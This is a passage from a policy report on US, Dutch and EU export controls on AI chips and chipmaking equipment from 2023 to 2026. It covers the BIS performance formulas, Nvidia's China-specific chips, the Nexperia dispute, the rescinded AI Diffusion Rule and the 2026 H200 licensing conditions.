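The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reached a similar view within a year. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) said that chips outside the original limits could offer "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. It did not accuse Nvidia of breaking the law, and the company's A800 and H800 chips complied with the original rule as written.

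### The 2023 formula

The new rule removed bandwidth from the test, as the law firm Baker McKenzie noted. That alone was enough to cover the A800 and H800, whose processing scores were above 4,800. BIS also tidied up the score, because exporters had complained that nobody had defined an "operation". It is now called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip performs per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is most of what an AI chip does. Datasheets count each step as two operations, so the formula has a factor of 2. The bit length is that of the longer number being multiplied. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its highest score counts. For the A100 at 16 bits, this gives 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, the same as before.

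A limit on processing alone would have left another way round. Suppose a designer cut an H100 into four equal chips. Each would have a TPP of about 3,960, comfortably under 4,800, and a buyer could put four of them together. BIS therefore added a second measure:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 Specs* lists the H100's die area as 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is its TPP of 15,800 divided by 814, or about 19.4. Cutting the chip into four would divide both the TPP and the area by four and leave the density unchanged. Only silicon with non-planar transistors counts towards the area, so a designer cannot lower the density by attaching a large piece of cheap silicon with older, planar transistors.

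BIS used the two measures to create two levels of control. For a chip designed or marketed for data centres, a seller to China faced these conditions:

| TPP | Performance density | What the seller needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | A licence, which BIS would normally refuse |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | A licence, which BIS would normally refuse |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | To notify BIS, which could object |
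| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | To notify BIS, which could object |

If a chip fits more than one row, the stricter treatment applies. If an H100 were split into four, each quarter would be in the second row and need a licence. A designer could still avoid the licence requirement by making the pieces smaller. One-tenth of an H100 would score about 1,580, just under the lowest limit, but a buyer would have to connect ten of them to match the original.

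Sellers of chips in the lower two rows notified BIS before exporting, and BIS had 25 days to respond. Gaming chips with a TPP under 4,800 were exempt, and more powerful ones could go through the same notice procedure. BIS said it did not want the limits to cover more and more consumer products as those products improved.

It also required licences for dozens more countries, because Chinese companies had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres abroad. Applications for those countries would usually succeed unless the buyer had its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

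### Just under the line: the H20

Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, to fit the new limits, and sold it from 2024. It belongs to the same family as the H100 but has a dense rate of only 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. Its TPP is therefore 296 × 8 = 2,368, and with a die of 814 square millimetres its performance density is about 2.9.

The H20 does not meet the full criteria in any row of the table, though it comes close in some. Its TPP is 32 short of the 2,400 in the third row. It exceeds the 1,600 in the second and fourth rows, but its density is too low for either. Nvidia therefore did not even have to notify BIS. The table below applies both rules to Nvidia's chips, using an area of 826 square millimetres for the A100 and A800.

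| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Bandwidth to other chips (GB/s) | Covered by 2022 rule? | Covered by 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

The density limit made the H20 expensive to produce for the computing power it provided. A chip with a processing performance score just under 2,400 needs at least 750 square millimetres of advanced silicon to keep its density below 3.2. The H20 used about as much silicon as an H100 but had only 15% of the H100's processing performance.

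But the formula doesn't count bandwidth between chips or memory, which both matter to buyers. Since BIS no longer measured this bandwidth, Nvidia could give the H20 the full 900 gigabytes per second that it had removed from the H800. The H20 also has 96 gigabytes of memory, which it can read at 4 terabytes per second, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100. When a finished model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, which often slows it down more than the arithmetic does. The H20 is therefore poor for training large models but much better for running them. Whether Nvidia should be allowed to sell it in China became a separate political dispute in 2025.

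### Memory, machines and foundries

In December 2024 BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory. According to the law firm Thompson Hine, this memory is critical both for training models and for running them at scale. A Chinese company that designed its own AI processor would need a supply of it. The new bandwidth limit is 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of the memory stack. BIS also used the foreign direct product rule here, so the limit applies to the South Korean suppliers. An exception allows some sales to US and allied companies operating in China.

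The control applies to memory sold separately. If a manufacturer has packaged the memory with a processor, officials judge the combined product mainly as a processor. Nvidia could therefore still ship H20s with their memory to China, but Samsung needed a licence to send similar memory to a Chinese chipmaker.

The December package also covered 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of related software tools, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). BIS restricted foreign-made items for 16 listed organisations. The package also introduced the provision under which a single chip can bring a foreign machine within US jurisdiction.

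Foundries such as TSMC presented a different problem, because they know a die's size and the process used to make it but may not know what the customer will do with it. A designer can describe an AI processor as something else, or order several modest dies and have another company package them into one powerful chip. In October 2024 it emerged that a Huawei AI processor contained a die made by TSMC, although Huawei had been under US restrictions for years.

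In a rule published on 16 January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) set out new checks for foundries and packaging companies, which it said the public had requested. A foundry must presume that a logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors, is a controlled data-centre chip. It can overcome the presumption in a few ways:

- The designer is one that BIS has approved, or meets conditions that include reporting to the foundry.
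- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed countries, and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company approved by BIS confirms the transistor count. In later years, a higher count is acceptable if the product has no high-bandwidth memory.

Transistor count is a cruder measure than TPP, but a foundry can estimate it from the chip's area and manufacturing process without understanding the design. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, far above the limit. Under the rule, a foundry that cannot establish what it is making now has to treat the chip as controlled.

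### Redesigns and Chinese substitutes

BIS received 43 relevant comments on the 2022 rule, and several critics thought the limits would help the Chinese chip industry they were meant to hold back. A member of Congress passed on a company's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones. Another commenter wrote that Chinese suppliers of chipmaking materials had already received a significant boost. Others pointed out that US companies spend much of the money they earn in China on research.

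The A800, H800 and H20 support the related complaint that thresholds invite redesign. Chipmakers can design products to fit any published limit, and Nvidia did so twice. However, BIS wrote that it wanted to focus on the most advanced technology without unduly interfering with commerce. It never intended to end the trade, so the sale of legal but weaker chips is consistent with its aim. The effectiveness of the limits depends on how much weaker those chips are. The A800 kept all of the A100's processing performance and two-thirds of its bandwidth. The H20 had 85% less processing performance than the H100, so the 2023 limits were much more effective for training, though less so for running models.

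BIS conceded that the controls might create an opportunity for Chinese companies, but said it had chosen "gateway items", which those companies need but do not make themselves. It promised to watch for substitutes and adjust the controls, and asked the public for evidence about Chinese capabilities. One commenter argued that China's armed forces mostly use older chips and could get advanced ones made at home if needed, though slowly and at significant cost. BIS answered that the most advanced weapons, and the supercomputers used to design them, depend on advanced chips. Even by the commenter's account, the controls would delay China and raise its costs, which is much of what a policy of maximum lead is meant to do.

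The reply about gateway items is more convincing for machines than for chips. A company that cannot buy an H100 may buy a slower Chinese processor instead, which helps fund the development of a better one. A chip plant that cannot get the right lithography machine has far fewer alternatives. By December 2024, the stated aims of the controls included impairing China's effort to build its own chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. The United States could not pursue that aim alone, because some of the most important machines came from the Netherlands and Japan. The Dutch government began requiring its own licences for some of them in 2023.

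## Europe's own export controls and the Nexperia dispute (2023–2025)

European suppliers hold about 92% of the lithography market, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026). In the wider market for machines that build circuits on wafers, the EU's share is less than 10%, while US companies hold about 40% and Japanese companies about 28%. The US government could therefore restrict many chipmaking tools under its own law, but for lithography it wanted the Dutch government's cooperation.

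### Licences for ASML's machines

ASML's EUV machines needed a Dutch export licence long before 2022 because they were on the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list. The first Trump administration lobbied against a sale to a Chinese chipmaker, and the Dutch government let the licence for it lapse in 2019. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

China could still buy deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use light with a longer wavelength. The best are immersion machines, which project the pattern through a thin film of water to sharpen it. A factory can use them to make chips at around 7 nanometres by exposing the same layer of the chip several times.

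After the US rule of October 2022, ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, but its Dutch staff could continue. US officials pressed the Netherlands and Japan to adopt their own restrictions, and the three governments reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023. The Dutch trade minister announced the new controls in March. From 1 September 2023, ASML needed a Dutch licence to export the NXT:2000i and later immersion models outside the EU. The rule named no country, and officials were to decide each application on its merits.

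ASML received licences to keep shipping until the end of that year. Shortly before they expired, the government partly revoked one covering the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. Bloomberg reported that US officials had asked ASML to cancel some of the shipments.

Two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, remained outside the Dutch rule. In October 2023 BIS claimed jurisdiction over them when they were bound for advanced Chinese plants, even if they contained very little American technology. For most of the following year, ASML needed US permission to ship either model to such a plant. The Dutch government introduced its own licence requirement for both models on 7 September 2024, which returned the decision to The Hague. ASML called this a technical change and expected no effect on its financial results. On 1 April 2025 the government extended its controls to some measuring and inspection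 equipment.

ASML could still sell simpler DUV machines without a licence, and it sold many. China's share of its sales rose from about 26% in 2023 to about 36% in 2024, partly because ASML was filling older orders. The controls limited which machines Chinese factories could get, but they did not reduce ASML's business in China over those two years.

ASML could also keep servicing machines it had already installed, though it needed licences for spare parts and software for the controlled models. In 2024, US officials pressed the Dutch to restrict this work further. Lithography machines gradually lose precision without maintenance, so a ban on servicing, unlike a ban on sales, would affect equipment that China already owned.

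### Updating the EU list without Russia

The Dutch controls applied only to exporters in the Netherlands. The usual way to extend them to the whole EU was through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which decides by consensus and includes Russia. The memorandum accompanying the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) attributes the small number of changes agreed by the international export control groups in 2024 to Russia's behaviour since its invasion of Ukraine.

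Several member states, including Spain, France and Italy, adopted national export control lists. The Commission warned of a patchwork of controls within the single market, and in April 2025 it recommended a procedure for coordinating the lists, according to its slides *EU Export Controls regulatory updates*. Most controls in the Commission's July 2026 compilation applied to every destination outside the EU, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

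National laws also differ on goods that are not on any control list. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026), fifteen member states, and Belgium in part, require a licence if an exporter has grounds to suspect a weapons-related or military use covered by the EU regulation. Germany, France and the Netherlands do not. A Swedish company must therefore apply for a licence if it suspects its customer is buying for the army of a country under an arms embargo, while a Dutch company need not apply on suspicion alone.

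On 23 May 2025, all 27 member states told the Commission that they had accepted commitments to control additional items. The Commission updates the EU's common control list to follow commitments made in the international groups, and it took these to include commitments on items that the Wassenaar Arrangement had not yet added to its own list. It adopted the new list on 8 September, and the list took effect on 15 November, after the period in which Parliament and the Council could object.

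After this change, Russia could no longer keep an item off the EU list. However, the Commission relied on the agreement of every member state, so a single EU government might still be able to block a future addition.

### What the 2025 list covers

The new entry for lithography shows why ASML's immersion machines had not been on the common list before. A formula estimates the smallest feature a machine can print:

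Smallest feature = wavelength × K ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can use, and K represents how well the rest of the process performs. Both the old and new entries set the limit at 45 nanometres. ASML's immersion machines use light of 193 nanometres and have an aperture of 1.35. The old entry sets K at 0.35, which gives about 50 nanometres, above the limit, so it did not cover the machines. The new entry sets K at 0.25, which gives about 36 nanometres, below the limit.

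The new entry in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) covers a machine only if it can also align each new pattern with the previous one to within 1.5 nanometres. The NXT:2000i and later models meet this condition, but the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i do not, so the Dutch national rule still governs their export.

The Commission also listed equipment for etching and for depositing thin layers, and the masks that carry circuit patterns in EUV machines. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) also lists software for extracting a chip's layout, and technology for making the newest type of transistor.

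AI chips come under a new code, 3A501. The EU copied the US formula for total processing performance but set the limit at 6,000 instead of 4,800. It left out performance density, the US safeguard against splitting a powerful chip into smaller ones. The H100 and H800 are well above the EU limit, but the A100, A800 and H20 fall below it and need no licence under this entry. A related entry covers computers and electronic assemblies that contain a listed chip.

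The regulation's example contains a mistake. It lists 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits as enough to reach 6,000, but 300 × 16 is 4,800, which is the US limit. The correct figure is 375 trillion. An exporter who relied on the example would wrongly think the A100, at 312 trillion, was covered.

Europe makes almost no chips this powerful, so the entry mainly affects companies that import and resell them. A German distributor now needs a licence from the German authorities to send H100s to China, and US law also applies to the chips. The EU list carries no presumption of refusal, unlike the US rule for China. The equipment entries probably matter more, because they cover goods that European companies make and China wants to buy.

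A further update took effect on 20 November 2026. It added more integrated circuits and chipmaking tools, including equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, according to AEB's *Check your material master*. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported that the new items include some advanced computing chips and assemblies.

### The Nexperia dispute

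Nexperia, a chipmaker headquartered in Nijmegen, makes diodes, transistors and other simple components. Many cost a few cents, and a car can contain hundreds of them. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company that the United States added to its Entity List in December 2024, owns Nexperia. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed firm. This change, known as the Affiliates Rule, would have covered Nexperia.

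The next day Vincent Karremans, the Dutch economic affairs minister, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law meant to keep essential goods available in an emergency. No minister had used it before. The order let normal production continue but allowed him to block or reverse company decisions that could harm Nexperia, its future as a Dutch and European business, or the supply chain it belongs to, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025).

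The Dutch government blamed Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who had also founded Wingtech. Its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) said that actions attributed to him involved improperly transferring assets, money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity. The government feared that Europe could lose the know-how and the ability to make the chips.

Members of Nexperia's board had brought a separate case before the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which hears disputes about how companies are run. The judges found "well founded reasons to doubt" how the company was being managed, according to Dutch News' *Minister to brief parliament on “historic” takeover at Nexperia* (2025). They suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote, and put all but one of the company's shares under a trustee's management.

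China's commerce ministry responded on 4 October by banning Nexperia's Chinese operations and their subcontractors from exporting certain products. The ban was effective because Nexperia's European factories made the wafers, but its plant in Dongguan, in southern China, cut most of the chips from them, then packaged and tested them. About 70% of shipments had come from Dongguan before the dispute, a manager of the Chinese business said in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). The ban left chips from Hamburg wafers stuck in China. In late October, Nexperia's headquarters stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying local managers had not kept to the agreed payment terms.

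Carmakers began to run short of chips within weeks. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada. In Europe, the shortage affected the car industry in several member states, and the German supplier Bosch put some workers on shorter hours. Other companies make similar components, but a carmaker has to test and approve a replacement before using it, which can take months even for a part that costs a few cents.

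The United States and China largely settled the immediate supply problem between themselves in a trade deal at the end of October. China agreed to let Nexperia's Chinese plants resume exports, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year. The Dutch government said on 6 November that it expected chips to reach customers within days. On 19 November Karremans suspended his order, calling China's steps to restore supply "a show of goodwill", but the court's measures stayed in place.

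The Dutch government said it had acted against mismanagement at one company, that the order was not aimed at any country, and that the court had acted independently. China's commerce ministry said the Dutch government had improperly interfered in a company's internal affairs and caused the disruption to world supply. The ministry welcomed the suspension of the order as a first step but wanted the order revoked.

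The court's decision supports the Dutch concern about management, since the judges reached their own view at the request of the company's directors. But it does not settle whether the minister also needed an emergency law. The American role made the Dutch account harder for China to accept. Court papers showed that in June 2025 US officials had told the Dutch that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive to be exempt from US restrictions. Karremans denied acting under US pressure. China's export ban was the immediate cause of the shortage, though China imposed it in response to the Dutch measures.

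The company remained divided a year later. By September 2026 the Chinese business had found other sources of wafers and restarted the Dongguan plant. That month Wingtech sought 8 billion yuan ($1.12 billion) in damages from Nexperia and others, accusing them of helping to enforce "discriminatory restrictive measures" by the Dutch (Zhang, 2026, *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*).

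Nexperia responded with a $2 billion claim in Amsterdam against Wingtech, Zhang Xuezheng and two of its own Chinese entities, which it accused of building a rival supply chain. Wingtech rejected the claim and said the court-appointed managers had discriminated against Chinese investors, according to *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times.

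On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million if it did not comply. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The officials running Nexperia then began asking investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake. The officials denied planning to break up the company, but Wingtech said they had proposed separating the Chinese operations, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

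### Why the EU did not declare a chip crisis

The Dutch minister acted under national law because the Chips Act gives nobody the power to overrule a chipmaker's management. The Council did not activate the act's crisis stage, so the Commission could not use its emergency powers and had to rely on information provided voluntarily, coordination with national governments and talks with China.

The act's legal test for a crisis was one obstacle, because lost car production alone does not meet it. The test requires wider harm, and China agreed to resume exports before the shortage had clearly caused it.

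Activating the crisis stage would probably not have produced many chips. The missing step was packaging in Dongguan, where the Commission cannot give priority orders. If it had bought chips jointly for several countries, it would have competed with carmakers for the same limited stocks.

Compulsory information requests would have been more useful, since officials needed to know which companies had stocks and which could switch suppliers. In an earlier study of supply risks, the Commission and the member states had used surveys, workshops and interviews to ask about chip use, stocks and suppliers. Companies did not have to answer, and the results were too limited to identify critical dependencies. Answers become compulsory only once there is a formal crisis, which may be too late to prevent it. The Commission proposed to change this in 2026.

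More factories for leading-edge chips would not have helped either. Nexperia's products were old and cheap, and Europe already made many of the wafers. It lacked approved substitutes for the parts and enough packaging capacity outside China. The EU's monitoring and its first simulation of a chip supply disruption, which the Commission and member states held in 2025, could at most have given some warning. China stopped the chips and released them under a deal made mostly with the United States.

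### China's wider restrictions

China had already restricted exports of materials that European chipmakers need. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its rule on ASML's machines, China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium. The controls took effect in August. The Commission says they put at risk the production of power electronics, communications equipment and optical components, which are among Europe's strengths.

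In July 2026 China banned exports of dual-use items to 14 EU organisations, including the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall and III-V Lab, a French laboratory that works on compound semiconductors. According to Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026), the ban was a response to the EU's Russia-related sanctions on 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong, not to chip controls. Foreign companies may not pass Chinese dual-use goods on to these organisations either, so the ban applies outside China, much as US re-export rules apply outside the United States.

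On 3 December 2025, two weeks after the Dutch suspended their order, the European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief responded to such pressures in a joint communication, *Strengthening EU economic security*. It called for earlier and better coordinated use of the EU's existing tools, and made reducing risky dependencies on foreign suppliers a priority. When the Commission proposed the new Chips Act in 2026, it cited the communication as support for urgent action on semiconductors.

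A communication is not a law. National governments still decide on export licences, and they still face pressure from Washington. In November 2026 the EU told the United States not to make Europe follow US restrictions on chip trade with China, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026).

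## A worldwide licensing plan is dropped and some sales to China are allowed (2025–early 2026)

Until January 2025, a company in Warsaw or Lisbon could buy any number of H100s without an American licence, which was required only for exports to China and several dozen other countries outside the EU. A week before Joe Biden left office, his administration issued a rule that required a licence to send such chips to any country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, argued that the most capable AI models could help people build weapons of mass destruction or mount cyberattacks, but could do a lot of good in the hands of companies that the US government had checked. The rule therefore sorted buyers by country and by how well they protected their chips.

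### Three tiers of countries

| Tier | Countries | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, including ten EU members, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No limit for companies with headquarters in the tier, once the buyer has signed certain undertakings |
| 2 | Every country not in the other two tiers | A national cap, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies |
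| 3 | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran | Officials normally refuse a licence |

BIS set the cap in total processing performance (TPP), the score it also uses for single chips. Each country in the middle tier got 790 million TPP, according to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the cap equals roughly 50,000 H100s. Malta had the same cap as India. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls, energy and technology security.

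Each buyer could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these orders did not count towards the cap. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that the overwhelming majority of orders were in this category, especially those from universities and hospitals.

Large data-centre companies could apply to become validated end users if they accepted US standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting. "National" status was open to companies from the top two tiers and let each one buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips for a given country over two years. "Universal" status was for companies from the top tier and had no overall limit, but a company could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power in middle-tier countries, and no more than 7% in any one of them. American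 companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. An American cloud company with a million chips could have put 250,000 in middle-tier countries, but no more than 70,000 of those in Poland.

Chips bought by validated companies did not count towards the national cap either, as BIS explained in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. A middle-tier country could therefore have hosted far more than 50,000 chips if the companies running them had passed American checks. In practice, the cap mainly gave the country's data-centre operators a reason to accept US security conditions.

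The rule also controlled model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and cannot run without. No US export control had covered them before. Exporting weights would have required a licence if the developer had kept them private and had used more than 10^26 operations to train the model. Perkins Coie estimated that this was about twice the training compute of the most advanced models at the time, so no existing model would have needed a licence. Published weights were exempt. Private models were also exempt if they were trained with less compute than it would take to match the best published one, so the threshold would rise as open models improved. The control also covered models that foreign companies trained abroad on controlled chips.

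The caps and the weights threshold of 10^26 operations fit together reasonably well. If an H100 runs at about 40% of its peak 16-bit speed during training, a country that put its whole allowance of 50,000 in one place could have trained a model of that size in about two months. A buyer with the 1,700 allowed under the small-order exception would have needed nearly five years, too long to be useful.

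### A line through the single market

Seventeen EU member states were in the middle tier: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary, Austria, Slovenia, Croatia, Romania, Bulgaria, Greece, Cyprus, Malta, Portugal and Luxembourg. Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden were in the top tier.

Goods normally move freely between all 27 EU countries. Under the American rule, a German company that bought chips without a licence had to certify that it would not pass them to anyone located or headquartered outside the top tier, so it could not have resold them to a Czech customer. It also had to promise not to rent such a customer enough computing power to train a model above the weights threshold. A Polish company opening a data centre in Berlin could not have used the top-tier exception, since its headquarters were outside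 the top tier, though officials would have been inclined to grant it a licence.

*Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* gave the European Commission's response the same day. The technology and trade commissioners objected to limits on "selected" member states and called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". They had complained to the outgoing administration and hoped to settle the matter with the next one. *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), a European Parliament briefing for a debate that February, reports that members argued the tiers divided the single market and undermined the EU's common approach to AI.

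Researchers and officials feared that the rule would derail plans to train models on European supercomputers, according to Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025). The EU had just chosen sites for its first AI Factories, publicly funded centres built around supercomputers, including two in Greece and Luxembourg. The Polish Institute of International Affairs' *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* predicted that middle-tier countries would import the most advanced models and warned of tension within the EU.

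### Why Washington dropped the rule

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave two reasons: the rule would have stifled American innovation with burdensome requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, called the Biden policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

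The European reaction shows that the diplomatic complaint was well founded. The effect on innovation is harder to judge, because no exporter had to comply with the caps. BIS promised a replacement, and on the same day it warned companies about the legal risks of using Huawei's Ascend AI chips and of letting Chinese developers train models on American ones. Because BIS had dropped the Diffusion Rule only by press release, most of it stayed on the books, unenforced, until BIS formally removed it in November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it was unclear during those eighteen months which parts of the rule still applied.

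### Europe's $40 billion of chips

With the tiers gone, the EU's access to American chips became part of trade negotiations. Under the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), published on 21 August, the EU plans to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also intends to adopt technology security requirements "in line with those of the United States", so that chips do not leak to "destinations of concern". The United States "will endeavour to facilitate" exports once the requirements are in place. The statement does not name China, but the South China Morning Post interpreted "destinations of concern" as a euphemism for it.

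None of this was binding. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU-US Joint Statement* described the statement as a political text without legal force. It also gave the security undertaking a much narrower reading than the statement itself suggests: the EU "only commits to work closely" with Washington to keep the best AI chips from untrustworthy parties. (The same document gives the planned purchase as €40 billion, not $40 billion, which at the exchange rate of the time was several billion dollars more.)

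The chips also had no obvious buyer. In *What the US-EU $40 Billion Chip Deal Means*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, the technology policy specialist Pablo Chavez counted about $26 billion in European programmes that might buy them, much of it for buildings and running costs. The energy purchases in the statement run to 2028, but the chip purchases have no date. Chavez also thought that the security clause could in effect restore the tiers if Washington approved exports one data centre at a time. Even then, Europe would have no guarantee of supply, and President Trump was already threatening to restrict chip exports to it.

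The tariff part of the deal has become law. The European Parliament's trade committee postponed its vote twice, according to the Parliament's *Agreement reached to put EU-US trade on a more stable footing*. The Council of the EU adopted the two regulations in June 2026, according to its *United States* page. They cut duties on American goods but do not require anyone to buy chips.

The most likely large buyers appeared in July 2026, when the Commission invited companies to bid for €10 billion of public money to build seven AI gigafactories, each with at least 100,000 advanced chips. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission hoped for another €20 billion from private investors. The combined total, roughly $34 billion, cannot all go on American chips, and it would fall short of the pledge even if it did. Each site would also have needed twice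 the basic allowance that the Diffusion Rule gave a whole country such as Poland. The EU and the US now disagree more on security, as the EU's rebuff to Washington in November 2026 showed.

### The H20: stopped, then taxed

Trump's officials first tightened the controls on China. In April 2025 they told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20, a chip it had designed to fit just under the 2023 limits. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also covered other chips with the H20's memory bandwidth or connection speed, which the 2023 formula had ignored. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge because it had built up stock and placed orders for a product it could no longer ship.

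Three months later, in July, the administration changed its mind. Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences, and Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, linked the decision to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. Lawyers questioned whether the government could take the money, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control statute forbids fees for licence applications. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not issued a regulation putting the arrangement into law.

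By then the Chinese government was discouraging sales of the H20, which the United States had blocked in the spring. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any "backdoor". Chinese officials then urged companies to avoid the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October.

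### The H200 and its conditions

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much better chip than the H20, to "approved customers" in China, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The US government would take a 25% cut. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, so its TPP is nearly seven times that of the H20, and it has more and faster memory than either. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits, and in 2026 Congress considered writing that ban into law.

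The rule followed on 15 January. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials no longer presume that they will refuse a licence if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and exchanges less than 6,500 gigabytes per second with its memory. They weigh each application instead. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names alongside the H200, scores about 20,900, so BIS seems to have drawn the processing limit around it. Older chips such as the H100 also fit. The seller must meet these conditions:

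- **American buyers come first.** The sale may not delay any US order for the seller's advanced chips or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve US customers.
- **Volume.** The computing power sold to China and Macau in a given model may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to US customers in that model since its launch.
- **Users.** The chips may not go to military or weapons users, who may not rent them remotely either. The seller must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other countries.
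- **Security.** The seller must describe how the buyer screens its customers and guards the site. A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass on models trained on them to users whom the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.
- **Testing.** An independent laboratory in the United States must check a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no better than the application claims.

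The volume condition removes the incentive to design special chips for China, at least by this route. It caps a chip's sales to China at half its US sales, so a chip that nobody buys in the United States does not qualify.

The testing condition helps explain how the government collects its 25%. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and the new policy covers only exports from the United States, so the chips have to enter the country first. On 14 January Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips (JD Supra, *A Mixed Bag of Chips*), and Nvidia pays it when the chips arrive. A tax on imports avoids the constitutional objection to the H20 arrangement.

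Oddly, the same restriction means that a Chinese company may get a licence for H200s in Shanghai, but officials still presume refusal if it wants them for its own data centre in another country.

BIS can check some of the conditions much more easily than others. Sales records show whether a company has kept to the 50% limit, and a laboratory can measure a chip's performance. The limits on users depend on what Chinese buyers tell Nvidia. BIS adopted technical limits in 2022 because exporters could rarely check such answers. The 2026 rule gives BIS the right to verify these answers but does not provide for inspectors inside Chinese data centres.

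### How many chips arrived

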